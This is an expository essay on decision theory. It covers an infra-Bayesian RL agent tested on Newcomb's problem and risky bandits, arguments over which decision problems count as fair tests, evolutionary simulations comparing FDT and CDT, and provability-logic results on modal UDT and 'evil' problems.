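In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept reinforcement learning agent of this kind. The agent stores only the members of each set that can determine a worst case, much as a polygon can be described by its corners. It compares a finite selection of policies, including random ones, and follows the one with the best worst-case score.

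One of their tests was Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected payoff is therefore

V(p) = 10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the payoff by 20α − 11, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing is better when it is below. At 0.55, every policy scores $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent always chose the best policy, switching to one-boxing when accuracy was above 55%.

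The result shows that the program calculates correctly. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An agent that simply maximised V(p) would have made the same choices. They contrast their agent with a causal agent, which would take both boxes, but an evidential agent would also take one box when the predictor is highly accurate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an infra-Bayesian agent could succeed where Bell and colleagues' learners fail, by discovering from experience that its rewards depend on its policy.

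The program also handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes, a small number of hypotheses, and no states, meaning that one choice doesn't change the situation the agent faces next. It couldn't handle the self-driving car, whose position depends on its earlier decisions.

### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

One objection to the theory is that an agent that always prepares for the worst will miss many good opportunities. Aryal and colleagues measured this loss in an experiment with two slot-machine arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has some chance of costing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not.

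The table shows results for the infra-Bayesian agent and for Bayesian agents that chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward lost by not following the best policy for the true world.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
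| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped a great deal when the Bayesian agent badly underestimated the danger, but made no difference when that agent had the right probability in a mostly risky setting. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times that of a well-informed Bayesian agent.

Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent need not rely on a single, very broad hypothesis. Suppose an opponent picks each bit in a sequence, and the agent can bet $1 at even odds that the next bit will be 1. One hypothesis is that the opponent chooses 1 with probability 0.6, so the bet is worth $0.20 on average. The other allows any behaviour, so the worst case is a loss of $1. If the agent gives the first hypothesis prior probability w, the bet scores 0.2w − (1 − w), and the agent accepts a single bet only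 if w is above about 83%. If it can bet many times, however, it can place a few bets as a test and stop if it loses too often. This keeps its losses small if the opponent is unpredictable and lets it gain a lot over time otherwise.

They prove a general result of this kind. Suppose some policy could learn to do well under every hypothesis on the agent's list. Then an agent that gives each hypothesis some prior probability and chooses the best policy for that prior will also do well under each of them, if it cares enough about the future. More precisely, its worst-case score will be close to the best that an agent told the right hypothesis in advance could guarantee. Being cautious about things the agent can learn safely therefore lowers its score mostly in the short term.

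The theorem doesn't help if a single mistake can cause permanent harm, because no policy can then learn safely under every hypothesis. It also doesn't specify which sets the agent should start with. In Newcomb's problem with a known predictor, worst-case choice loses no reward, because Nirvana removes every environment in which the predictor is wrong about the agent. The loss depends on how much else the designer leaves uncertain. It can be large when the designer could have supplied a good estimate of the danger, as in Aryal and colleagues' mostly safe worlds.

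## Which decision problems are a fair test

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem far richer than two-boxers, and critics of CDT often treat this as evidence against it. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, so being richer isn't evidence of having chosen well. To judge a decision theory by its results, we therefore need to know which problems are a fair test.

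### The argument from wealth

People sometimes argue that one-boxing is rational because it has the higher expected return. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that this begs the question. The expected return is the quantity that EDT maximises, and causal theorists deny that a rational agent should maximise it. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation:

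1. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT end up richer on average than followers of CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. Therefore EDT gives rational advice in Newcomb's problem and CDT does not.

Causal theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer on average but deny that this is because they choose more rationally. Gibbard and Harper concluded that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agrees in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, saying that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because the opaque box was already empty when they chose.

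Lewis argued that one-boxers need not accept even the general moral that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. No predictor could carry out an announced policy of filling the opaque box only for people she expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. If one-boxing were the irrational choice, it would be strong evidence of $1 million, and so would be rational under EDT after all. The same is true of two-boxing. If the two choices were tied, neither would be irrational and the box would always be empty, but then taking both would be better by $1,000, so they would not be tied. An evidential agent can therefore never be sure, when choosing, that the irrational choice will be the one that pays. Lewis called the result a standoff because each side can consistently keep its own view of what the money shows.

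Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad way of deciding. They imagine a rule that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most problems, but its followers would do well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. In their view, Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds only to the choice she foresees, so a causal theorist who could be relied on to take one box would find that box full.

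They add that "this problem rewards irrationality" can be a good explanation when there is separate evidence that a theory is flawed, as there is for the alphabetical rule. Using that explanation alone against a new theory assumes the point in dispute. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that one-boxing is rational. A predictor can reward everyone who would make a certain choice, whatever their reasons, and the choice could still be a mistake.

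### How much behaviour may count

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if its outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They claim that FDT seems to do better than CDT and EDT in all fair problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate. How many problems the claim covers depends on what counts as behaviour. The table lists three readings from narrowest to widest, and each also admits the problems in the rows above it. All three allow chance events, such as the weather, as long as these are equally likely for every agent being compared.

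| What the payoff may depend on | Problems this admits | Theory whose defenders can claim the best results |
|---|---|---|
| The physical act | The umbrella, the smoking lesion | CDT |
| Behaviour given the observations the agent actually received | Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, Death in Damascus | Timeless decision theory |
| Behaviour given any observation | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, counterfactual blackmail, counterfactual mugging | UDT, and FDT when it chooses whole policies |

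On the act-only reading of fairness, a problem is fair only if agents who act the same way get the same payoff, apart from luck. Newcomb's problem fails this test because an agent who takes one box gets $1 million if the predictor expected that choice and nothing otherwise. CDT, EDT and FDT agree about most of the remaining problems. The smoking lesion is an exception, because a simple version of EDT recommends giving up smoking, which is a harmless pleasure in this problem.

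The Smoking Lesion problem is a fair test only if the lesion is equally common among followers of each theory. In Neal's version, the lesion makes people more likely to use a decision rule such as CDT, so CDT agents would get cancer more often whether or not they smoked. People who abstained would be healthier on average, although abstaining would not improve their health. FDT also recommends smoking here, so its defenders can't treat every difference in welfare as evidence of who chose well.

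Yudkowsky distinguishes the two wider readings. He associates the middle one with a version of timeless decision theory, his forerunner of FDT, in which the agent updates on its observations before choosing. Newcomb's problem is fair on this reading because the agent sees the same thing whether the opaque box is full or empty, and the predictor has forecast what the agent will do on seeing it. With transparent boxes, an agent may see an empty box because of what it would have done on seeing a full one. Its payoff then depends on its behaviour in a situation that never arises, so the problem is fair only on the widest reading, which Yudkowsky gives as the fair class for updateless theories.

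### Problems that reward the procedure

The prize for alphabetical choosers fails on all three readings. Suppose two people are offered an apple or a pear and both take the apple, one because she likes apples and the other because "apple" comes first alphabetically. They behave alike, and would do so again if the predictor repeated the offer, but only one wins the prize. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a mind reader who gives $1 million to anyone she predicts will follow EDT. Someone who made all the same choices by another method would get nothing.

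Another of their examples is harder to classify. This mind reader pays $1 million to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude it because it punishes agents for what they would do in a different problem. But being offered Newcomb's boxes is itself an observation, so the widest reading, taken literally, would count the problem as fair. Suppose an agent will meet this mind reader and then face Newcomb's problem, and both predictors are perfect. A policy of taking one box earns nothing from the mind reader and $1,000,000 from the box. A policy of taking both earns $1,000,000 from the mind reader and $1,000 from the boxes, $1,000 more in total. An agent that ranked policies for the whole sequence would therefore take both boxes. So whether the mind reader is unfair to one-boxers depends on whether the two encounters are treated as one problem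 or two.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a further obstacle to defining a fair problem precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while a causal or evidential agent might win. This seems unfair, but the problem still counts as fair if the test is whether outcomes depend only on actions. If the copy goes left, everyone who goes left loses, whatever their reasons.

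They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with the result of a causal agent that must act differently from a copy of itself. That seems right for this game, but they know of no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another, and such a counterpart may not always exist. They also have no simple formal test for fairness and say they don't know what it would mean, formally, for a decision theory to be optimal. Their claim about fair problems therefore rests on the examples they have tried, and they report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

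### Whether the test is circular

If each theory does best on some class of problems, its supporters could win the argument by calling that class fair. Schwarz makes this charge in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. If the dependence is evidential, which evidential theorists will say is the right standard, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz sees a reading of "depend" on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, though not all, but he considers it tailored to FDT.

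The best reply is the extensional definition of fairness, which compares agents who would behave alike and doesn't rely on any decision theory's idea of dependence. Anyone can check that Newcomb's problem meets this definition without first deciding whether a choice can affect a past prediction.

Another reason to prefer the widest of the three readings doesn't rely on UDT or FDT. A theory that did best on every problem in the widest class would also do so in the narrower ones, whereas success in the narrowest class doesn't show how a theory would do on the rest. The class can't include all problems, because someone could always punish the followers of a particular theory for following it. Behaviour is a natural limit, since a decision theory is supposed to select behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point, that an agent can choose what it does even if it can't choose which procedure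 it runs.

A causal theorist could accept this definition and still two-box. The definition lets us test which theory brings the best results in fair problems, but the causal theorist denies that the best results always come from rational choices. An agent that sees a full box cannot now change what it would have done if it had seen an empty one.

### Equal opportunities

Wells develops this position by asking whether the agents had the same opportunities. In his *Bluecomb* case, the opaque box contains $1 million if an observer judges that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers will be much richer, but only because of their eyes, and each of them could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is the same. If the predictor uses a brain scan to look for a neural property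 common among one-boxers, people with the property get a chance at $1 million and the others don't.

The comparison is convincing if the property is only a statistical sign of how someone will choose. Two people who would choose alike could then get different scan results and find different amounts in the box, as in Bluecomb, so the problem would not be fair on any of the three readings. The comparison is less convincing if the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, because any two agents who would choose alike would then face the same boxes.

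In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) questions whether two-boxers lack the opportunity to get rich. He draws on Harry Frankfurt's examples about free will. In one such example, a chip in Jones's brain monitors for a pattern that must occur before he can decide to vote for McCain. If the pattern appears, a neurosurgeon called Black will make Jones vote for Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama on his own. Many philosophers would say Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, because Black would have prevented it.

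Ahmed turns this into a Newcomb problem. Jones can press M, which normally pays nothing, or O, which pays $1,000. The chip watches for a pattern that must occur before Jones can decide to press M. If it appears, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an additional $1 million. Jones presses O, the pattern never appears, and he gets $1,000. Ahmed reasons as follows:

1. Jones had an opportunity to press M, because nobody would have stopped him.
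2. He had no opportunity to press M without getting $1 million, because Black had made sure that anyone who pressed M would be paid.
3. So he had an opportunity to get $1 million.

A causal theorist who denies that Jones ever had this opportunity must reject one of the first two steps. Rejecting the second commits them to saying that Jones could also have voted for McCain in the original example, which some philosophers would accept. If they instead reject the first, they must say that Jones couldn't have pressed M because the pattern was absent, which is awkward when their theory requires Jones to compare the two buttons. Ahmed's conclusion is conditional, so his argument has no force against someone who thinks Jones could have voted for McCain.

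### Wells's coin toss

Wells also tries to use the argument from wealth against EDT. He needs a problem in which evidential agents do worse even though everyone has the same opportunities. A problem in which evidential agents refuse to look into the opaque box isn't enough. With a predictor that is 90% reliable, an evidential agent would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking, but for any smaller fee it would still end up richer on average than a causal agent.

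In *Newcomb Coin Toss*, a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which makes no difference to what is inside. It can look at a light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. A predictor has already set the light according to the contents of the box and its forecast of the agent's choice:

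| | Predicted: takes it for free | Predicted: buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | On | On or off at random |
| Invoice | On or off at random | Off |

Suppose the predictor is perfect and an evidential agent sees that the light is on. If the agent buys the box, the predictor foresaw this, and the light could be on only if the box held the cheque, so buying gains $3,000 for certain. If it takes the box for free, the probability of a cheque is two-thirds, so it gains about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, buying loses about $3,667 on average and taking the box for free loses $4,000 for certain. The agent would therefore buy the box whether the light is on or off.

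Before looking, however, the agent expects to lose $2,000 on average by buying the box and to gain $1,000 by taking it for free. Since it knows it would buy the box after looking, it pays the $2,000 fee and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal agent pays no fee, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000. The coin gives both agents the same chance of a cheque, so Wells concludes that the evidential agent is poorer because it chose irrationally.

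An evidential theorist could say that the evidential agent does worse because it can't bind itself to taking the box for free. Wells answers that the causal agent can't bind itself either, so this doesn't explain the difference between them. His answer works against an evidential agent that uses history-level evaluation. But an evidential agent that chose a whole policy in advance would take the box for free whatever the light showed, because no policy changes the contents. It would gain $1,000 without needing to bind itself.

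In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed defends EDT by denying that Wells has described a problem in which Wells's main claim is true. He finds four decision problems that Wells's example could describe and argues that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in all of them, though typically with better opportunities. He also offers another case in which the opportunities are equal and causal agents end up poorer. If Ahmed is right about the four problems, he has answered an objection to EDT but hasn't supported it by Wells's standard, because a richer agent with better opportunities may not have chosen better. Only the additional case could count against CDT by that standard.

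### An evolutionary simulation

A more direct comparison is to let agents with different theories compete. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated populations in which agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce and those with lower payoffs were more likely to die. In each generation, he replaced 1% of the agents this way and gave another 0.1% a random type. He left out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity, so the main rivals were CDT and FDT.

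In Topper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population had equal numbers of FDT agents, causal agents, who always defect, and "Cooperators", who always cooperate. Before each game, players received a signal of their opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. Their expected payoff in the first generation was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for causal agents and 3.1 for Cooperators.

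Topper ran this game with 10,000 agents for 750 generations, and FDT came to dominate. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than causal agents. At about 65%, they gained an advantage. FDT also took over when causal agents initially outnumbered FDT agents about nine to one, but only if mutation kept introducing new types.

This game isn't a fair test by the definition above, because the signal reveals an agent's type and not how it will behave. Suppose a new type of agent followed the same rule as the FDT agents but sent a different signal. FDT agents that recognised it as a different type would defect against it, so it would earn less for the same behaviour, like the reformatted CliqueBot. An evidential agent that could recognise its own kind would probably have done well too, since EDT also recommends cooperating with a copy.

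Topper's version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is a better test, because the predictor responds to what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. The small prize was 1,000, the large prize 10,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. By Topper's formulas, an FDT agent earns 9,910 on average and a causal agent earns 1,100. FDT agents took over a population of 3,000 so quickly that the result after 200 generations was the same even when every agent started out causal.

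He then chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, keeping the accuracy above 50%. FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs. If the accuracy is p, one-boxing is better only when the large prize is more than p/(2p − 1) times the small one. At 60% accuracy, for example, the large prize must be more than three times the small one. Below that threshold, an FDT agent also takes both boxes, so neither theory has an advantage.

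In the last game, each player guessed a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. The population was divided equally between FDT agents, causal agents and agents who guessed at random. In the first round, FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right, and causal agents guessed 23.68. FDT eventually settled at about 78% of the population and CDT at 22%. But Topper had programmed the causal agents to leave other causal agents out of their forecasts, which he admits made them rather shallow. CDT doesn't require this, because an agent can predict what others like it will guess without believing that it controls their guesses. If the causal agents had done so, both types would have guessed 20 in the first round, which would have been exactly right.

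The simulations compare behaviour, so they can't show which reasoning is correct. A simple program that took only the large box when it was full, and both boxes otherwise, would have spread as fast as FDT at 99% accuracy. Average payoffs also depend on how often each kind of agent meets each situation. With Topper's original prizes, an FDT agent sees a full box 99% of the time and a causal agent 1% of the time. But among agents who see a full box, causal agents get 11,000 and FDT agents get 10,000.

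Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to compare theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish causal agents generally do better by that measure, although he admits he can't prove it is the right test. A designer choosing a program to release has good reason to use the population average, because that choice determines how often the program will find a full box. But an agent already looking at a full box would need another reason to leave the small prize behind.

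## What can be proved about fair decision problems

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that one decision theory might match or beat every rival on fair problems, if somebody can define fairness precisely. Benja Fallenstein turned the extensional definition into a formal model. In this model, no theory does best on every fair problem, but a weaker kind of optimality is possible.

### Agents that prove things about their universe

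Fallenstein's model treats the world as a program U() that can call the agent's program A(). It builds on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, in which Vladimir Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem as such a program. There, U() calls A() once to determine whether the opaque box is filled and again to determine which boxes the agent takes, then returns the payoff.

The agent has the source code of both programs, but it can't run U() to see what will happen, because U() would call A(), which would run U() again, and neither would ever finish. The agent looks for proofs about U() instead.

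*From halting oracles to modal logic* gives a small example in which the universe returns 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The agent checks whether Peano arithmetic proves the sentence "if I take action 1, the universe returns 10". It takes action 1 if there is a proof and action 2 otherwise. The sentence follows directly from the universe's code, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. To be sure of discovering when no proof exists, the agent needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop, so the results below are about ideal agents.

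Fallenstein states the model in *provability logic*, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a logic for investigating what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. Its main symbol is a box, and □X means "Peano arithmetic proves X". If A₁ means that the agent takes action 1 and U₁ means that it gets the best outcome, the agent in the example follows the rule

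A₁ ↔ □(A₁ → U₁)

where ↔ means "if and only if" and → means "if … then". A *modal decision theory* is a rule of this kind that works for any universe. It may refer to the universe only inside a box, because the agent can only prove things about the universe. The universe may refer to the agent's action outside a box, because it can run the agent.

The agent and the universe are defined in terms of each other, and circular definitions can have no solution or more than one. No agent can take action 1 if and only if it doesn't take action 1, whereas every agent satisfies the rule "take action 1 if and only if you take action 1". A theorem of provability logic guarantees exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, when all the self-references are inside boxes, so any modal theory paired with any decision problem produces exactly one action and one outcome. For example, if an agent takes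 action 1 if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does, then it takes action 1 by Löb's theorem, the result used in the five-and-ten problem.

The model can now express fairness as a formula. Let a and b be the actions of two agents, and let P(a) be the outcome of problem P for an agent whose action is a. The problem is *provably extensional* if provability logic proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

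In words, two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. A universe that only runs the agent and uses the result always meets this condition. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem meets it because the predictor makes its forecast by running A(). An "action" in the model can also be a whole policy, so Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which has four policies with a fixed payoff for each, fits too.

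A universe whose payoff depends on proofs about the agent may fail the fairness condition. Suppose it pays only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes action 1. One program always takes action 1. Another takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so both programs take action 1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the second program takes action 1. The universe pays only the first program, although the two behave alike.

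### Evil problems

In 2012 a LessWrong user called drnickbone described a variant of Newcomb's problem aimed at timeless decision theory (TDT). The predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. It then offers the boxes to a real agent, which may follow any decision theory. A TDT agent reasons that its choice will match the simulation's, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent can work out that the simulation took one box, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000.

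An agent gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, whatever theory it follows. The TDT agent gets less because it takes one box, so it isn't penalised for following TDT as such.

Fallenstein generalised the argument. For any modal theory T with at least two actions to choose from, the "evil" problem works as follows:

1. Find out which action T takes on this same problem.
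2. Run the actual agent.
3. Give the agent the best outcome if its action differs from T's, and the second-best outcome if it is the same.

The first step is circular, but the theorem about boxed self-reference guarantees that it has an answer. Suppose the answer is action 1. This answer depends only on T, so it stays the same when a different agent faces the problem. Action 1 therefore gives every agent the second-best outcome, and action 2 gives every agent the best one, so the problem is extensional. T takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes action 2 gets the best.

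That program has an evil problem of its own, in which action 1 gives the best outcome. Every other modal theory has one too, so no modal theory is optimal on all provably extensional problems.

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses (2021)* presents the same kind of argument to philosophers. It supposes that followers of some theory do at least as well as any other agent in every fair problem, then constructs a problem in which they end up with $1,000 less than followers of another theory. The argument assumes, at least provisionally, that this problem is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably disagree, given their view of the game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent. But evil problems meet the extensional definition of fairness, so excluding them would require a narrower definition.

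An agent can't always avoid this disadvantage by randomising. In another of drnickbone's problems, the agent picks one of ten boxes. The predictor has worked out how likely a TDT agent is to pick each box and put $1,000,000 in the least likely one, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The least likely of ten boxes can't have a probability above 10%, so a TDT agent has at most a 10% chance of the prize. It does best by picking each box with equal probability. The money is then in box 1, and any other agent that works this out can take it.

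Another suggestion was to add a random bit to each TDT agent's code, so that an agent might differ from the predictor's simulation and know it. This could help against one simulation, but each variant would still have its own evil problem. Variants that could prove their decisions were separate would also stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, much like CliqueBots whose code is formatted differently.

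### Whether the rival has chosen better

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the rival in such problems wins only because it has information that an agent following T lacks. To beat T, the rival has to work out what T recommends and then respond, which takes longer than applying T alone. An agent with eleven years to think may beat one with ten, but this doesn't show that it reasons better. If the agent following T were told what the rival chose, it could do equally well.

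A program that always takes action 2 wins on this problem by luck, or because someone who knew what T would do selected it. Christiano's objection is therefore a good reason not to conclude that the rival is the better theory. But it doesn't show that a theory could be optimal on every extensional problem, because T with the extra information is a new theory with an evil problem of its own.

Whether T could have done better also depends on which kind of counterfactual is meant. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes physical counterfactuals, in which a different agent replaces the original, from logical counterfactuals, in which the same agent acts differently. Replacing T can lead to a better outcome in its evil problem. But if T itself had chosen action 2, the universe's calculation of T's action would presumably also have given action 2, and T would still have got the second-best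 outcome.

The logical comparison seems closer to what people want to know when they ask whether an agent chose well, but Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran studied the physical comparison because it seemed easier to analyse. To their surprise, they soon proved a theorem.

### Searching for the best provable outcome

The theorem concerns *modal UDT*, Slepnev's translation of updateless decision theory into provability logic. Modal UDT uses the same kind of proof search that Soares and Fallenstein applied to retro blackmail. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, tries the actions in order, searching for a proof that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, or action 1 if it finds none.

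On its own evil problem with two actions, modal UDT can prove that its action matches the one the universe has calculated, and therefore that it gets the second-best outcome. A proof that some action led to the best outcome would then also prove that modal UDT doesn't take that action. But modal UDT would take the action if it found such a proof, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. No such proof exists, so modal UDT moves on to the second-best outcome, immediately proves that action 1 leads there, and takes it. A program that always took action 2 would have got the best outcome.

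Modal UDT can do better if it has more axioms. Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, when it can use φ in its proofs, gets the best outcome that any agent could get. The argument runs as follows:

1. In an extensional problem, each action leads to the same outcome for every agent. Let φ list these facts, for example "action 1 leads to the second-best outcome, and action 2 leads to the best".
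2. Let j be the best outcome that any action leads to, and let i be the first action that leads to it. Using φ and extensionality, the agent can prove "if I take action i, I get outcome j".
3. The search therefore stops at this sentence, if it hasn't stopped already.
4. Suppose it had stopped earlier, at a proof that some other action leads to some outcome. The agent would take that action. Since the axioms are true, it would also get that outcome.
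5. That outcome can't be better than j, because no action leads to anything better. If it is j itself, the other action comes before i in the list, but i was the first action that leads to j. So the search can't have stopped earlier, and the agent takes action i.

Step 4 also shows why spurious proofs do no harm here. Modal UDT takes the action named in the first proof it finds, so it gets the outcome proved to follow from that action.

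The theorem is consistent with the result about evil problems because the added axiom depends on the problem. With the right axiom, modal UDT gets the best outcome on the evil problem for the original version, but this new version fails on a different evil problem of its own.

This form of the theorem is fairly weak, since the agent can learn from φ what every action leads to, and any decent agent would choose well knowing that. Christiano suggested a stronger version, which *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves. It covers any provably extensional problem and any rival modal theory. If modal UDT is given a true axiom from which it can prove which action the rival takes and which outcome the rival gets, it will do at least as well as the rival.

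The proof is similar. Suppose the rival takes action 2 and gets the third-best outcome. Because the problem is extensional, modal UDT can prove that it would also get the third-best outcome by taking action 2. Its search stops there at the latest, and stopping earlier gives an outcome at least as good. This makes Christiano's point about information precise. On extensional problems, a rival can beat modal UDT only if modal UDT can't prove the rival's action and outcome.

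Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that adding a sufficiently strong statement that arithmetic is consistent is enough, so the axioms need not mention the problem or the rival. The weakest such axiom is that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove a contradiction. A stronger one is that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that it proves a contradiction, and the series continues in this way. A result in George Boolos's work on provability logic implies that, for any question the model can express, some axiom in this series settles it.

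The second axiom in the series is enough to solve the two-action evil problem above. With it, a new version of modal UDT can prove that the original takes action 1, so the new version takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. For every provably extensional problem, all versions of modal UDT past some point in the series are optimal. No single version is optimal on all of these problems, because every version has an evil problem of its own.

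These axioms contain no information about payoffs, so the complaint that φ gives the solution away doesn't apply to them. Modal UDT does badly on an extensional problem only when its proof system is too weak to prove what its actions lead to. But the theorem covers only extensional problems, the model leaves out chance, and the agent can't tell from the theorem how strong a system it needs.

### When a predictor relies on proof

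A predictor that runs the agent's program learns what the agent does, but one that searches for a proof of what the agent does may not find it, so its response depends on what it can prove. Patrick LaVictoire, who worked out the example with Herreshoff, showed that modal theories can't be optimal in general when the universe depends on proofs in this way.

Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and two outcomes, good and bad. In one universe, which we can call the a-universe, the outcome is good if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes a. In the b-universe, the outcome is good if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes b. An agent that always takes a gets the good outcome in the a-universe, and an agent that always takes b gets it in the b-universe. No modal theory gets it in both:

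1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Peano arithmetic were inconsistent. It would then prove every sentence, so every search for a proof would succeed. A modal theory depends on its universe only through such searches, so it would take the same action in both universes.
2. Peano arithmetic can prove what step 1 establishes, which is that if it is inconsistent, the theory takes the same action in both universes.
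3. Now suppose that the theory gets the good outcome in both. Peano arithmetic must then prove that it takes a in the a-universe and b in the b-universe, so it proves that the two actions differ.
4. Together with step 2, this gives a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove this only if it is inconsistent. It is consistent, so no modal theory gets the good outcome in both universes.

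A modal theory could still take a in the a-universe and b in the b-universe, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does both, because Peano arithmetic can't rule out that all the theory's searches succeed.

The proof relies on restricting agents to learning about the universe only through proofs. Without this restriction, a program could compare the text of U() with two stored examples and take a in one and b in the other, and this would be easy to prove in Peano arithmetic. The program would get the good outcome in both, but it would need the right answer for each universe written into it in advance.

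A stronger predictor also removes this difficulty. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* considers predictors that use Peano arithmetic with a hundred added consistency axioms. In the comments, LaVictoire points out that a modal agent can then win in both universes by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. The stronger system can prove that a search fails because it can assume that ordinary Peano arithmetic is consistent.

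One version of modal UDT adds another consistency axiom whenever a search fails. In some problems, the predictor can't work out what this version will do, even though the predictor's axioms are stronger than any the agent uses. In one of these problems, a program that always takes the same action does better than the agent.

Even with a single universe, looking for proofs can lead modal UDT to a bad choice. In a variant of the five-and-ten problem, action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. A program that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome, since there can be no proof that it does otherwise. But modal UDT can prove that if it takes action 1, then Peano arithmetic proves that it doesn't. It therefore concludes that action 1 leads to the worst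 outcome, and takes action 2.

This example is a bigger problem for the logical comparison than evil problems are. Fallenstein had proposed that an action leads to an outcome if it's provable that it does and not provable that the agent doesn't take the action. The second condition is meant to exclude spurious proofs. Both conditions hold here for the claim that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, so modal UDT counts as having chosen optimally, even though it seems clear that it should have taken action 1.

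Under these results, whether Newcomb's problem is fair depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor runs the agent, the problem is extensional and the optimality theorem applies. If it fills the box only when it can prove that the agent will take one box, two agents that both take one box can find different amounts inside. This would not happen if the predictor could prove the right answer for every agent it might meet, but no consistent proof system that a computer could use can do that for all possible programs.

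### Programs that read each other's code

The same issue arises when the agent faces a second player. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study programs that read each other's source code before playing one round. The researchers want programs that never cooperate with an opponent that defects, but that can cooperate without being identical, as CliqueBots must be.

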